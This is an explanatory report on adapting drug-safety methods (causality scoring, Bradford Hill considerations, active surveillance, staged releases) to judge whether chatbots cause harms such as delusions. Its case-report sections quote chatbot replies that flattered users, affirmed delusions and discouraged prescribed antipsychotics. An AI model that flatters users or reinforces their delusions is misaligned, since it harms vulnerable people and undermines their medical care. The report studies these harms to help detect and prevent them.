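### Did the model write it, and did it do the damage?

To blame a chatbot for a harm, an assessor has to establish both that the chatbot produced the output and that the output caused the harm. If the assessor is 90% sure that the chatbot gave the advice, and 50% sure that the advice, if given, caused the injury, the chance that the chatbot caused the injury through that advice is 45%.

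A complete transcript from the provider's records normally shows what the model wrote. Without one, investigators can rebuild the conversation and run it many times on the same version, with the same system prompt and tools. If 12 of 200 replays produce the dangerous advice that a user remembers, the user's account is believable, and the provider has learned that the fault appears about 6% of the time. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, so the user may be telling the truth. But replays cannot show that the advice caused an injury, because the user may have ignored it or already decided to do the same thing.

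The bromide case is weak on both counts. The doctors had no access to the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning, which shows that the model could suggest it. But the man may have used version 4.0, and nobody knows how he worded his question. By his account, he had also read about the dangers of salt and decided to experiment on himself, so ChatGPT may have suggested the substitute without giving him the idea for the experiment. Bromide "probably" caused his psychosis, but it is only "possible" that ChatGPT caused him to take it.

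When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment. That response addresses who was responsible, but not what caused the man to take bromide.

### Where the drug tests stop working

Most of the evidence that drug assessors use has a rough counterpart for chatbots.

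| Evidence for a drug | Counterpart for a chatbot | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Hours of use, or the number of replies that support a false belief | Heavy use may be a symptom of the illness |
| Drug level in the blood | The transcript | It records what the person received, not what they believed |
| Dechallenge | The person stops using the chatbot, or the provider withdraws the version | Medical treatment often starts at the same time, and the person remembers the conversation |
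| Rechallenge | The person goes back to the chatbot | The version may have changed, and the replies will differ |

Because an AI's replies vary, a negative rechallenge is much weaker evidence than it is for a drug. If 2% of conversations go wrong, a person who has 30 more conversations has a 55% chance of seeing no fault. Rechallenge is impossible once a provider has deleted the version involved, so providers should keep each version for as long as complaints about it are likely to arrive.

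Some faults appear only after hundreds of messages, so an investigator who pastes the last question into a new chat will miss them. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) mentions simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. To replay a conversation faithfully, an investigator needs the full transcript and the product's saved memory as it stood on the day of the incident.

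### Delusions in published case reports

The closest case to a dechallenge and rechallenge is that of "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional in California. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. Its replies included warnings that it could never replace him, but also the line "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared, and she went home and resumed using ChatGPT. Three months later, the delusions returned.

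However, other things also changed when she stopped and restarted using the chatbot. In hospital, the doctors gave her antipsychotics and withheld her attention deficit disorder medication, methylphenidate, a stimulant that can itself cause psychosis. Before the relapse, her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had again lost sleep while travelling.

When a patient has taken several drugs, Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring each one and suspecting the one with the highest score. Scored as a drug, the chatbot gets 2 points for timing, 1 for improvement on stopping, 2 for the relapse and 1 for objective evidence, and loses 1 for other possible causes. Its total is 5, which rates as "probable". Methylphenidate gets the same points plus one more, because earlier reports have established that it can cause psychosis. The stimulant is therefore the stronger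 suspect, but only because of the question about earlier reports, which puts any new kind of product at a disadvantage.

The chatbot's score also depends on what counts as the same product. By the time of the relapse, Ms. A's ChatGPT had been switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. If GPT-5 is a different product, the relapse was not a rechallenge, and GPT-4o's score falls to 3, or "possible". Pierre and colleagues conclude from the long chat logs that chatbots clearly played a part in forming her first delusions, but they accept that the second episode supports a more coincidental role.

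An assessor should also score each harm separately. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his 30s who became manic after taking a large amount of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in six nights. The transcript includes chatbot replies such as "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin still consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

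There is better evidence that ChatGPT caused a different harm, his refusal of treatment. The transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he declined it. This evidence is not conclusive, because he stopped taking the drug again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots. After recovering, he gave the same prompt to another company's model, which suggested seeing a doctor. One attempt proves little about either model, but a provider could easily repeat the comparison a thousand times.

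Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report a similar problem in a 19-year-old who already had psychosis when his heavy chatbot use came to light. The chatbot encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors moved him to long-acting injections and helped him cut back on the chatbot. He improved over about three months, but because both changes happened together, it is unclear which one helped.

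*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness. With a log this long, doctors can check whether her delusions began before or after the replies that supported them.

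### Deaths and the states' lawsuits

A death removes much of the evidence that these scales rely on, since nobody can observe what would have happened after the person stopped using the chatbot. A typical suicide case would score 2 points for timing and 1 for objective evidence, and lose 1 because depression alone could explain the death. The total of 2 means "possible", however disturbing the transcript is.

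*KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) discusses a 56-year-old man from Connecticut whose conversations with ChatGPT became delusional over a few months. ChatGPT's replies supported his feeling that people were watching him. He killed his mother and himself in August 2025. He had a history of harmful drinking and had previously attempted suicide, and a psychiatrist who read the transcripts saw a typical course of psychosis. So although the transcripts are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it.

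On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, that these harms were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports how the states say the harm happens: OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and ChatGPT then reinforces their delusions.

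OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In this reply, OpenAI defended the product's design but did not address what caused any particular death.

The courts may not settle that question either. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally let a state win by proving that a company deceived the public, without proving that the product injured a particular person. Lawyers also choose their cases, so the complaints are not a measure of how common such harms are.

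Fortune notes that all the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. The states respond that the current version is not clearly safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of its protections do not work as intended. Tests of the current version can help settle that dispute, but they cannot show what an earlier version wrote to someone who has since died.

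### Judging the evidence as a whole

A single case is seldom enough to establish a new drug reaction. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* page explains that its staff judge a series of reports using the considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. Hill meant them as aids to judgement, and a real cause may fail several of them. The only strict requirement is that the cause come before the effect. The table applies Hill's considerations to the claim that chatbots cause or worsen delusions.

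| Consideration | Question | Evidence on chatbots and delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among users? | Unknown without a fair comparison group |
| Consistency | Do different observers find it in different places? | Case reports from the US, Canada and Britain, several involving ChatGPT |
| Specificity | Is the harm particular to this exposure? | No, since drugs, sleep loss and illness cause similar delusions |
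| Timing | Did the exposure come first? | Often unclear, though chat logs can help |
| Dose | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Many cases involve heavy use, which may be a symptom |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, because chatbots tend to agree with their users |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other known facts? | It predicts more psychosis as use grows, which case reports cannot test |
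| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Patients improved, but they also received treatment |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Yes, one person can draw another into a shared delusion |

The case for a mechanism is good, but the evidence on strength and timing is poor. Bergson and colleagues' hospital study only partly addresses this. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee and found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

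Seventeen of the 28 cases were first psychotic episodes, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes. Chatbots may be especially risky early in the illness, but people in a first episode may also turn to a chatbot because nobody is treating them yet. Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But GPT-4o came out 17 months into a study of about 40 months, and both chatbot use and doctors' interest in it grew over the study. The timing is therefore only weak evidence against GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

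### When the illness leads to the chatbot

People who take antidepressants attempt suicide more often than people who don't, largely because depression is the reason for the prescription. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The same problem arises in judging harm from chatbots if people turn to them because they are lonely, sleepless or already losing touch with reality. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites evidence that people at raised risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways.

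The effect can be large. Suppose 10,000 people in a town of 100,000 are in distress. This year, 1 in 100 of them will have a psychiatric crisis, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the others. Half of the distressed people use chatbots heavily, but only a tenth of the others do.

| | People | Crises | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 distressed, 9,000 others | 50 + 9 = 59 | 0.42% |
| Everyone else | 5,000 distressed, 81,000 others | 50 + 81 = 131 | 0.15% |

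In this example, heavy users have 2.8 times the rate of crises, even though chatbots cause none of them. The same confounding could hide a benefit if chatbots calmed some of the distressed people who used them.

Drug regulators have used randomised trials to deal with this problem. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. Because patients were assigned at random, differences in how ill they were could not easily explain the gap. No patients died by suicide, so even these trials could not measure the drugs' effect on suicide deaths.

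A provider could randomly give some users a version designed to challenge delusions and compare them with users of the current version. Distressed people would be equally common in both groups. The trial would have to be very large. If 1 in 10,000 users has a psychotic crisis each year and the new version halves that rate, the trial would need roughly 470,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The biggest chatbot companies have enough users, but they do not know who ends up in hospital, so they would need users' consent to link their data with health records.

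Researchers can also compare different periods in the same patient's life. If Ms. A's logs showed far more chatbot use in the days before each crisis than in her ordinary weeks, her family history could not explain the difference, because it was the same throughout. Lost sleep still could, because it varies from week to week and people who are awake at night may spend more time on their phones. Another approach is to compare people who used different chatbots for the same kind of distress, much as drug researchers compare two medicines for the same disease.

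Researchers could also check whether emergency calls fall when a model is unexpectedly out of service. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest that governments collect data on how long outages last, mainly to limit the economic damage, and researchers could use the same data for this test. An outage of a few hours would be too short to reveal much about delusions but might reveal something about acute crises. For slower harms, Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow people forward in time and include their chat logs, which could show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

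### Whether to wait for proof

Those who want to wait have reasonable arguments. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day, and Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarm about chatbots could be a moral panic. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of chatbot users who reported a mental health condition used the tools for psychological support. Restrictions could leave some of these people with no support at all.

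A warning can do harm even when the evidence behind it is good. Lu, Zhang and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2014 that young Americans took fewer antidepressants and had more drug poisonings after the FDA's warnings about antidepressants. Other researchers dispute that poisonings are a good measure of suicide attempts, but the possibility of harm is a fair reason to consider a warning's side effects before issuing it.

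Drug regulators nonetheless act before they are certain. American rules require a company to add a warning about a serious hazard once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if the link is not definitely established. Stein and colleagues point out that the FDA uses its monitoring to add warnings and, in extreme cases, to remove a drug from the market. The EU Code similarly requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of involvement for reporting. If regulators acted only on "certain" cases, they would have to wait for patients to fall ill, recover and fall ill again, and could never act on a death.

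Reasonable suspicion is the better standard for AI too, provided that responses that could do more harm require stronger evidence. Barring distressed people from chatbots altogether could hurt many of them, so it should require good evidence that chatbots do more harm than good. Correcting a bad answer requires much less evidence. OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 without proving that it had made anyone ill. In the British case, the transcript shows that ChatGPT discouraged a prescribed antipsychotic, and a provider can fix that without knowing whether the advice changed what the patient did.

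## Looking for harm without waiting for reports

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States alone, but doctors reported few of them while the drug was on sale. Merck launched it in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004. Regulators might have confirmed the danger sooner through active surveillance, such as searching medical records. AI providers can search their own records every day, but those records rarely show what happened to the user afterwards.

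### Why doctors missed the heart attacks

Suppose a doctor has 20 older patients on rofecoxib, and 1 in 100 people like them has a heart attack each year without the drug. Without the drug, the doctor would expect one heart attack among the 20 every five years. If rofecoxib doubles the risk, the doctor would expect one every two and a half years, a difference nobody could notice in a single practice. Among a million patients, the same doubling means 10,000 extra heart attacks a year. The FDA scientist David Graham (2004) told senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that this combination of a common illness and millions of users had worried him since 2000.

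Many rofecoxib patients also had joint diseases that raise the risk of heart attack, so their heart attacks could easily be attributed to the disease instead of the drug. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found no report of an acute heart attack with rofecoxib in VigiBase before the last quarter of 2003. The statistical measure EB05 crossed its usual threshold of 2 a year later, just after Merck had withdrawn the drug. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 such reports, and about 93% of them concerned heart attacks from before the withdrawal. EB05 peaked at 48.5 in 2008, almost four years after the drug was withdrawn.

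Coding may partly explain the prolonged lack of reports before 2003. Patadia and colleagues searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two related terms, but their list doesn't include the plainer MedDRA term "myocardial infarction", under which earlier reports could be filed. Still, the surge in reports after the withdrawal is a clear example of stimulated reporting and shows how many cases had gone unreported.

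### What the trials and the records showed

The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that compared high-dose rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, mainly to see which was gentler on the stomach. Patients on rofecoxib had 20 heart attacks and those on naproxen had 4, over almost the same length of treatment. The November 2000 article on the results left out three of the 20. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) revealed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication.

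Merck argued that patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on naproxen because naproxen was protective, not because rofecoxib was harmful. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, put the reduction at about 14%. They also combined the randomised trials in order of date and found that the data up to the end of 2000 already showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack in patients on rofecoxib compared with control groups. This evidence existed nearly four years before the drug was withdrawn, but regulators and the company failed to act on it.

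The APPROVe trial settled the matter by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo in people with a history of bowel polyps. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues counted 46 patients with heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events among 1,287 on the drug, and 26 among 1,299 on placebo. After allowing for time in the trial, the risk on rofecoxib was 1.92 times the risk on placebo.

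Meanwhile, Graham had been working with Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation with more than 6 million members in California. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) began with 1.4 million members who had taken rofecoxib or a similar painkiller. Of these, 8,143 had a serious heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease (the cases). They matched each case with about four other members of the same age, sex and region (the controls), and compared what everyone was taking on the date of the event. Epidemiologists call this a nested case-control study. The table compares rofecoxib with celecoxib, its main rival, which 126 cases and 491 controls were taking.

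| Daily dose of rofecoxib | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio against celecoxib | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg or less | 58 | 188 | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.17 |
| More than 25 mg | 10 | 8 | 3.58 | 1.27 to 10.11 |
| All doses | 68 | 196 | 1.59 | 1.10 to 2.32 |

Before the researchers adjusted for other illnesses and medicines, the overall ratio was only 1.32. Doctors had been giving celecoxib to people with weaker hearts, which made rofecoxib look safer than it was. The records did not reliably show who smoked or took aspirin, so the team telephoned 817 of the controls and found no important differences in either habit between users of the different drugs. The result for high doses is alarming but rests on 18 people.

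The study took nearly three years, and Graham presented it only weeks before Merck withdrew the drug. Graham's team first used the Kaiser results to estimate nearly 28,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They later estimated 88,000 to 140,000, using the higher risks from Merck's own trials.

Patadia and colleagues suggest that health records could have provided a warning much earlier. In a European network covering 30 million people, the risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib already appeared to be 4.5 times normal in the third quarter of 2000. But that figure is probably too high. The network recorded 49 heart attacks in about 5,560 patient-years on the drug that year, or 8.8 per 1,000 patient-years. Graham and colleagues cite similar rates, from 7.9 to 12.4, in the comparison groups of other painkiller studies. Much of the apparent excess may therefore come from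 comparing arthritis patients with healthier people. An early search of the records would have been reason enough to start a careful study, which would still have been needed.

### Asking about every patient

In prescription-event monitoring, a method used in England, researchers ask doctors what happened to every patient on a new drug. Doctors list every event, even a broken leg, whether or not they suspect the drug caused it. Layton and colleagues studied about 15,000 rofecoxib patients this way, but the doctors recorded only about 20 heart attacks and similar events in nine months, too few to show whether the drug caused them. The method works better for harms that are rare in people not taking the drug.

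Telephoning patients uncovers many more reactions than waiting for voluntary reports. In their comparison of two eye medicines, Contreras-Salinas and colleagues called 246 patients on glaucoma drops up to three times and recorded 94 reactions. The manufacturer, where the researchers work, had received 75 voluntary reports from about 195 million daily doses sold. Per dose, the researchers recorded over 16,000 times as many reactions by phone, though not every dose sold is used.

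All 94 reactions were mild, and most were eye irritation that the product information described. Only 3% were missing from that information, compared with 25% of the voluntary reports. The calls were much better for measuring how often known reactions occur, but the voluntary reports were better for finding unexpected ones.

### Sentinel and its distributed queries

The FDA's Sentinel System searches the insurance claims of a large part of the American population. Participating insurers and health care organisations keep their own data, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System's Distributed Data Network*. Each converts its records into the same format. A coordinating centre writes one program, for example to count serious infections among new users of a drug, and sends it to all of them. They run it behind their own firewalls and return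 totals without names, so the FDA never holds the patients' records.

In April 2024 the Sentinel network covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA used it to investigate 11 new safety signals. One investigation began with a published report about a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a beta blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to measure how often children took beta blockers and how often their blood sugar fell, and it changed the product information.

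Sentinel has been less successful at finding harms that nobody suspected. The FDA now routinely scans the claims of people on widely used new drugs for any unusual diagnosis, and by late 2025 it had done so for eight products. Two scans produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after a first look. The other results mostly matched what trials had already shown. Those drugs may have few hidden dangers, or claims may be too crude to reveal them. For example, a claim can show that a doctor billed for treating a liver problem, but it often lacks the test results that would show how bad the problem was. The FDA has begun adding detailed health records to supply this kind of information.

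New drugs also need time to build up enough users to study. The FDA planned Sentinel studies for 12 drugs at approval. For seven of them, it was still waiting at the end of 2024 to see whether enough people would take the drug.

Building the system was slow and expensive. Congress required it in 2007, and the FDA launched the full version in February 2016. The spending limit for the pilot alone rose from $100 million to $135 million, according to Citeline's *Cap On Mini-Sentinel Funds Raised To $135 Mil.* Part of the money comes from fees on drug companies, and the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) records negotiations with the industry over whether those fees would continue. The FDA's *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge* describes a temporary contract to keep the system running until the agency awards the next long-term contract.

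### Testing every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with several health care organisations in 1990, can check new vaccines weekly. Analysts compare *c*, the number of cases seen so far, with μ, the number they would expect if the vaccine were harmless. When *c* is larger than μ, they calculate

score = *c* × ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

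The score measures how much better the cases fit the observed rate than the expected one. For a single test at the end of the study, a threshold of about 1.4 would keep the chance of a false alarm near 5%. Each additional check is another opportunity for a false alarm, so frequent checks require a higher threshold. The threshold is about 3.5 if analysts plan to continue until the expected number of cases reaches 10.

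Suppose the analysts expect three seizures by week 12. Nine seizures would score 9 × ln 3 − 6 = 3.9 and raise an alarm. Eight would score 2.8, so they would wait for another week's data. This kind of testing helped show by early 2008 that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more fever-related seizures than separate injections, about one extra seizure for every 2,300 children.

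### Comparing people with themselves

Vaccinated and unvaccinated children differ in many ways, some of which no database records. Self-controlled designs avoid that problem by studying only people who had the harm and comparing different periods in each person's life. If a vaccine has no effect, seizures should be no more common in the week after the injection than in other weeks at the same age. Genes, family history and most long-term habits don't distort the comparison because they are the same in both periods. An investigator could compare different periods in Ms. A's chat logs in the same way.

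Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, tested a case-crossover design on British records. For each of about 3,200 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared the three months before the event with up to four earlier three-month periods. The patients were taking rofecoxib in 42% of the periods just before the event and 29% of the earlier ones, which gives an estimated risk 1.83 times as high with the drug as without it. The design showed a clear excess risk using only data from the drug's first two years on sale. A nested case-control study of the same database needed three years of data to show one, and its final estimate was much lower, at 1.18.

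The larger figure may be too high. Everyone in the study had started rofecoxib before falling ill, but some of the earlier periods may fall before the person's first prescription. Those periods count as unexposed even if the drug is harmless, so the comparison is biased towards finding a risk. The design also cannot rule out that a bad arthritis flare both led to a prescription and strained the heart.

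### The 1999 rotavirus vaccine

Combining reports and records worked much better for RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. American regulators licensed it in August 1998. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but officials listed the condition on the label and asked doctors to watch for it.

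By 7 July 1999 the American vaccine database, VAERS, had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares this with the number that chance would produce. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and 51 in 100,000 infants normally develop the condition each year. In the week after each dose, the expected number was therefore

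1,500,000 × (1/52) × 51/100,000 ≈ 15

Of the 15 infants reported to have intussusception, 12 had fallen ill within seven days of a dose. That count alone gave no reason for alarm, but the timing was suspicious. Doctors also report only some of the cases they see, and VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years.

CDC then checked medical records. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota it was 292. These rates were based on one child in California and three in Minnesota, and neither result was statistically significant. But fewer than 0.7 cases would be expected by chance in the two places combined, and the probability of four or more would be about 1 in 200. This rough calculation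 is fairly persuasive because the VAERS reports had already suggested a risk in that week.

On 16 July CDC recommended postponing the vaccine. Postponing it until better data arrived carried little risk in the United States, where the next rotavirus season was at least four months away. The larger studies confirmed the danger. In 19 states, intussusception was 37 times as likely in infants three to seven days after their first dose as in unvaccinated infants, and a study of 463,277 children found it was 30 times as likely, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. In October the manufacturer recalled the vaccine, which had caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated.

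RotaShield's harm was much easier to spot than rofecoxib's because intussusception is rare and dramatic, and it came within days of the dose. Reports may also reveal AI harms that are as sudden and unusual. A modest rise in depression among millions of users would be more like rofecoxib's heart attacks, and finding it would require active methods.

### What conversation logs show

A health record may show that a patient collected a medicine and later had a heart attack, but not whether the patient swallowed the tablets. An AI provider's logs, by contrast, show exactly what the model wrote and when, but rarely what the person did next. In the earlier example of the travel app Rovella, the log would contain the wrong malaria dose and the hospital would have a record of the child's vomiting, but nobody would automatically connect the two.

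In December 2024, Anthropic published Clio, the first well-known system for studying such logs on a large scale. Anthropic's model Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description without personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title. The system discards groups with too few users, so analysts see "requests for help with children's medicines" without seeing any family's conversation. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $50, far less per case than a drug report.

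Clio can reveal unexpected uses, including misuse that people try to hide. But Dai and colleagues point out that a collection of all chats is quite different from a set of reports about bad experiences. People still have to decide which groups of chats are dangerous. The privacy rule also removes some of the cases a safety team would most want to see. If the minimum were 50 users, a faulty dose given to 30 families would not appear in the results.

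Later studies searched for particular risks. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support or personal advice, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In January 2026 Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more favourably than others. A provider that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of them, which is a strong reason to read logs.

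Researchers can measure outcomes more directly by questioning users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an automated analysis of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, a survey of more than 4,000 users and a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people. Trial participants who used ChatGPT most also reported more loneliness and dependence. But they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

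A provider could also adapt prescription-event monitoring by contacting a random sample of people a week after they asked about medicines, and asking what they took and whether anyone fell ill. Some would not reply, and those who had been badly hurt might be the least likely to. Even so, a few thousand answers would provide information about what happened after the conversations, which logs don't record.

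### OpenAI's estimates and the problem of rare conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. These estimates show how many people in serious distress use ChatGPT, but not that it harmed them, since about 5% of American adults think seriously about suicide in any given year.

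OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a great deal. Suppose 0.1% of users are in a crisis. A classifier, a program that sorts conversations, detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 100,000 users, it gives these results:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
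| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are right. If the provider warned a relative or called an ambulance for every flag, it would be wrong 11 times out of 12. A milder response, such as showing a helpline number, would do much less harm when the flag was wrong.

The classifier also flags almost 11 times as many people as are really in crisis, so the share of flagged users is a bad estimate of how common the problem is. Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rates:

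true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, as it should. But if the real false-alarm rate is 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate falls by more than half, to about 0.04%. OpenAI did not publish the error rates behind its figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far to trust them.

Checking the flagged conversations with a second classifier helps. If it were as good as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. But two language models will often make the same mistakes, so people should also review a sample of the flagged conversations. They should read some conversations that neither model flagged too, because the provider won't otherwise learn what both models miss.

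### Releasing a model in stages

A provider can limit the damage from a new fault by releasing a model to a few users first and testing the logs as they grow. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and the old version gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 20,000. The provider gives the new version 1% of the traffic, or 100,000 conversations a day, so it expects 5 dangerous answers a day. If the new version gives dangerous answers twice as often, it will give about 20 in two days instead of the expected 10. The formula for weekly vaccine testing then gives a score of 20 × ln 2 − 10 = 3.9, above the threshold of 3.5. A full release would have produced about 2,000 dangerous answers in the same two days.

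This works only if the provider measures the right thing. Before releasing the overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI tested it on a small share of users, and the results looked good because those users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. A test that counted how often the model endorsed stopping prescribed medication might have revealed a problem.

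A short trial will miss slow harms, whatever it measures. In the APPROVe trial of rofecoxib, the extra heart attacks and strokes became apparent only after 18 months. Graham and colleagues doubt that the drug was safe before then, because there were too few early events to reveal a difference. The same uncertainty would apply to dependence on AI or a gradual loss of skills. A provider could keep a small random group of users on the older version for several months, though it would have to fix any serious fault in that version too.

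### Who can check a provider's figures

Almost all the large log studies come from the companies whose products they describe. The studies may still be accurate, and companies have published unflattering results. But Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right, and that independent researchers rarely get the data they need. When a company chooses the classifier, the definition of harm and the publication date, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model improved or the measurement changed.

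The EU's Code gives independent evaluators access to models for testing, so they can measure how often a model answers a suicidal user badly. To estimate total harm, they also need to know how many suicidal users the model has, and they still have to get that figure from the provider.

A regulator could use distributed queries like Sentinel's, sending the same program to several AI companies, each of which would run it on its own logs and return only totals. Using identical definitions would make the results easier to compare, and no conversation would leave the company. However, an AI provider would be searching for faults in its own product, whereas an insurer that searches its claims for heart attacks has little reason to protect the drug's reputation.

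Inspectors would therefore need to test the provider's honesty and competence. They could open ordinary-looking accounts and hold 200 conversations that contain known problems. If the company's search found 120 of them, its sensitivity would be 60%, and the regulator could use that figure to correct the totals. Inspectors would have to tell the company afterwards which accounts to leave out of its statistics.

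Governments may also need a legal power to demand data from AI companies. Stein and colleagues point to the United Kingdom's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to supply data. They suggest starting with simple figures such as the volume of use by industry, region and purpose. Companies may object that publishing these figures would show competitors where the market is growing, so a regulator might have to publish some of them late or in broad categories. Voluntary reporting would be easier, but the companies with the most to hide could decline to take part.

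### Privacy and models without logs

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and European law gives health information special protection. Many business customers also have contracts that stop the provider from reading or keeping their conversations. Monitoring that ignored these limits would break promises to users and might drive away the most vulnerable. Stein and colleagues see two acceptable options: analysing conversations in a way that protects identities, or asking people to donate them.

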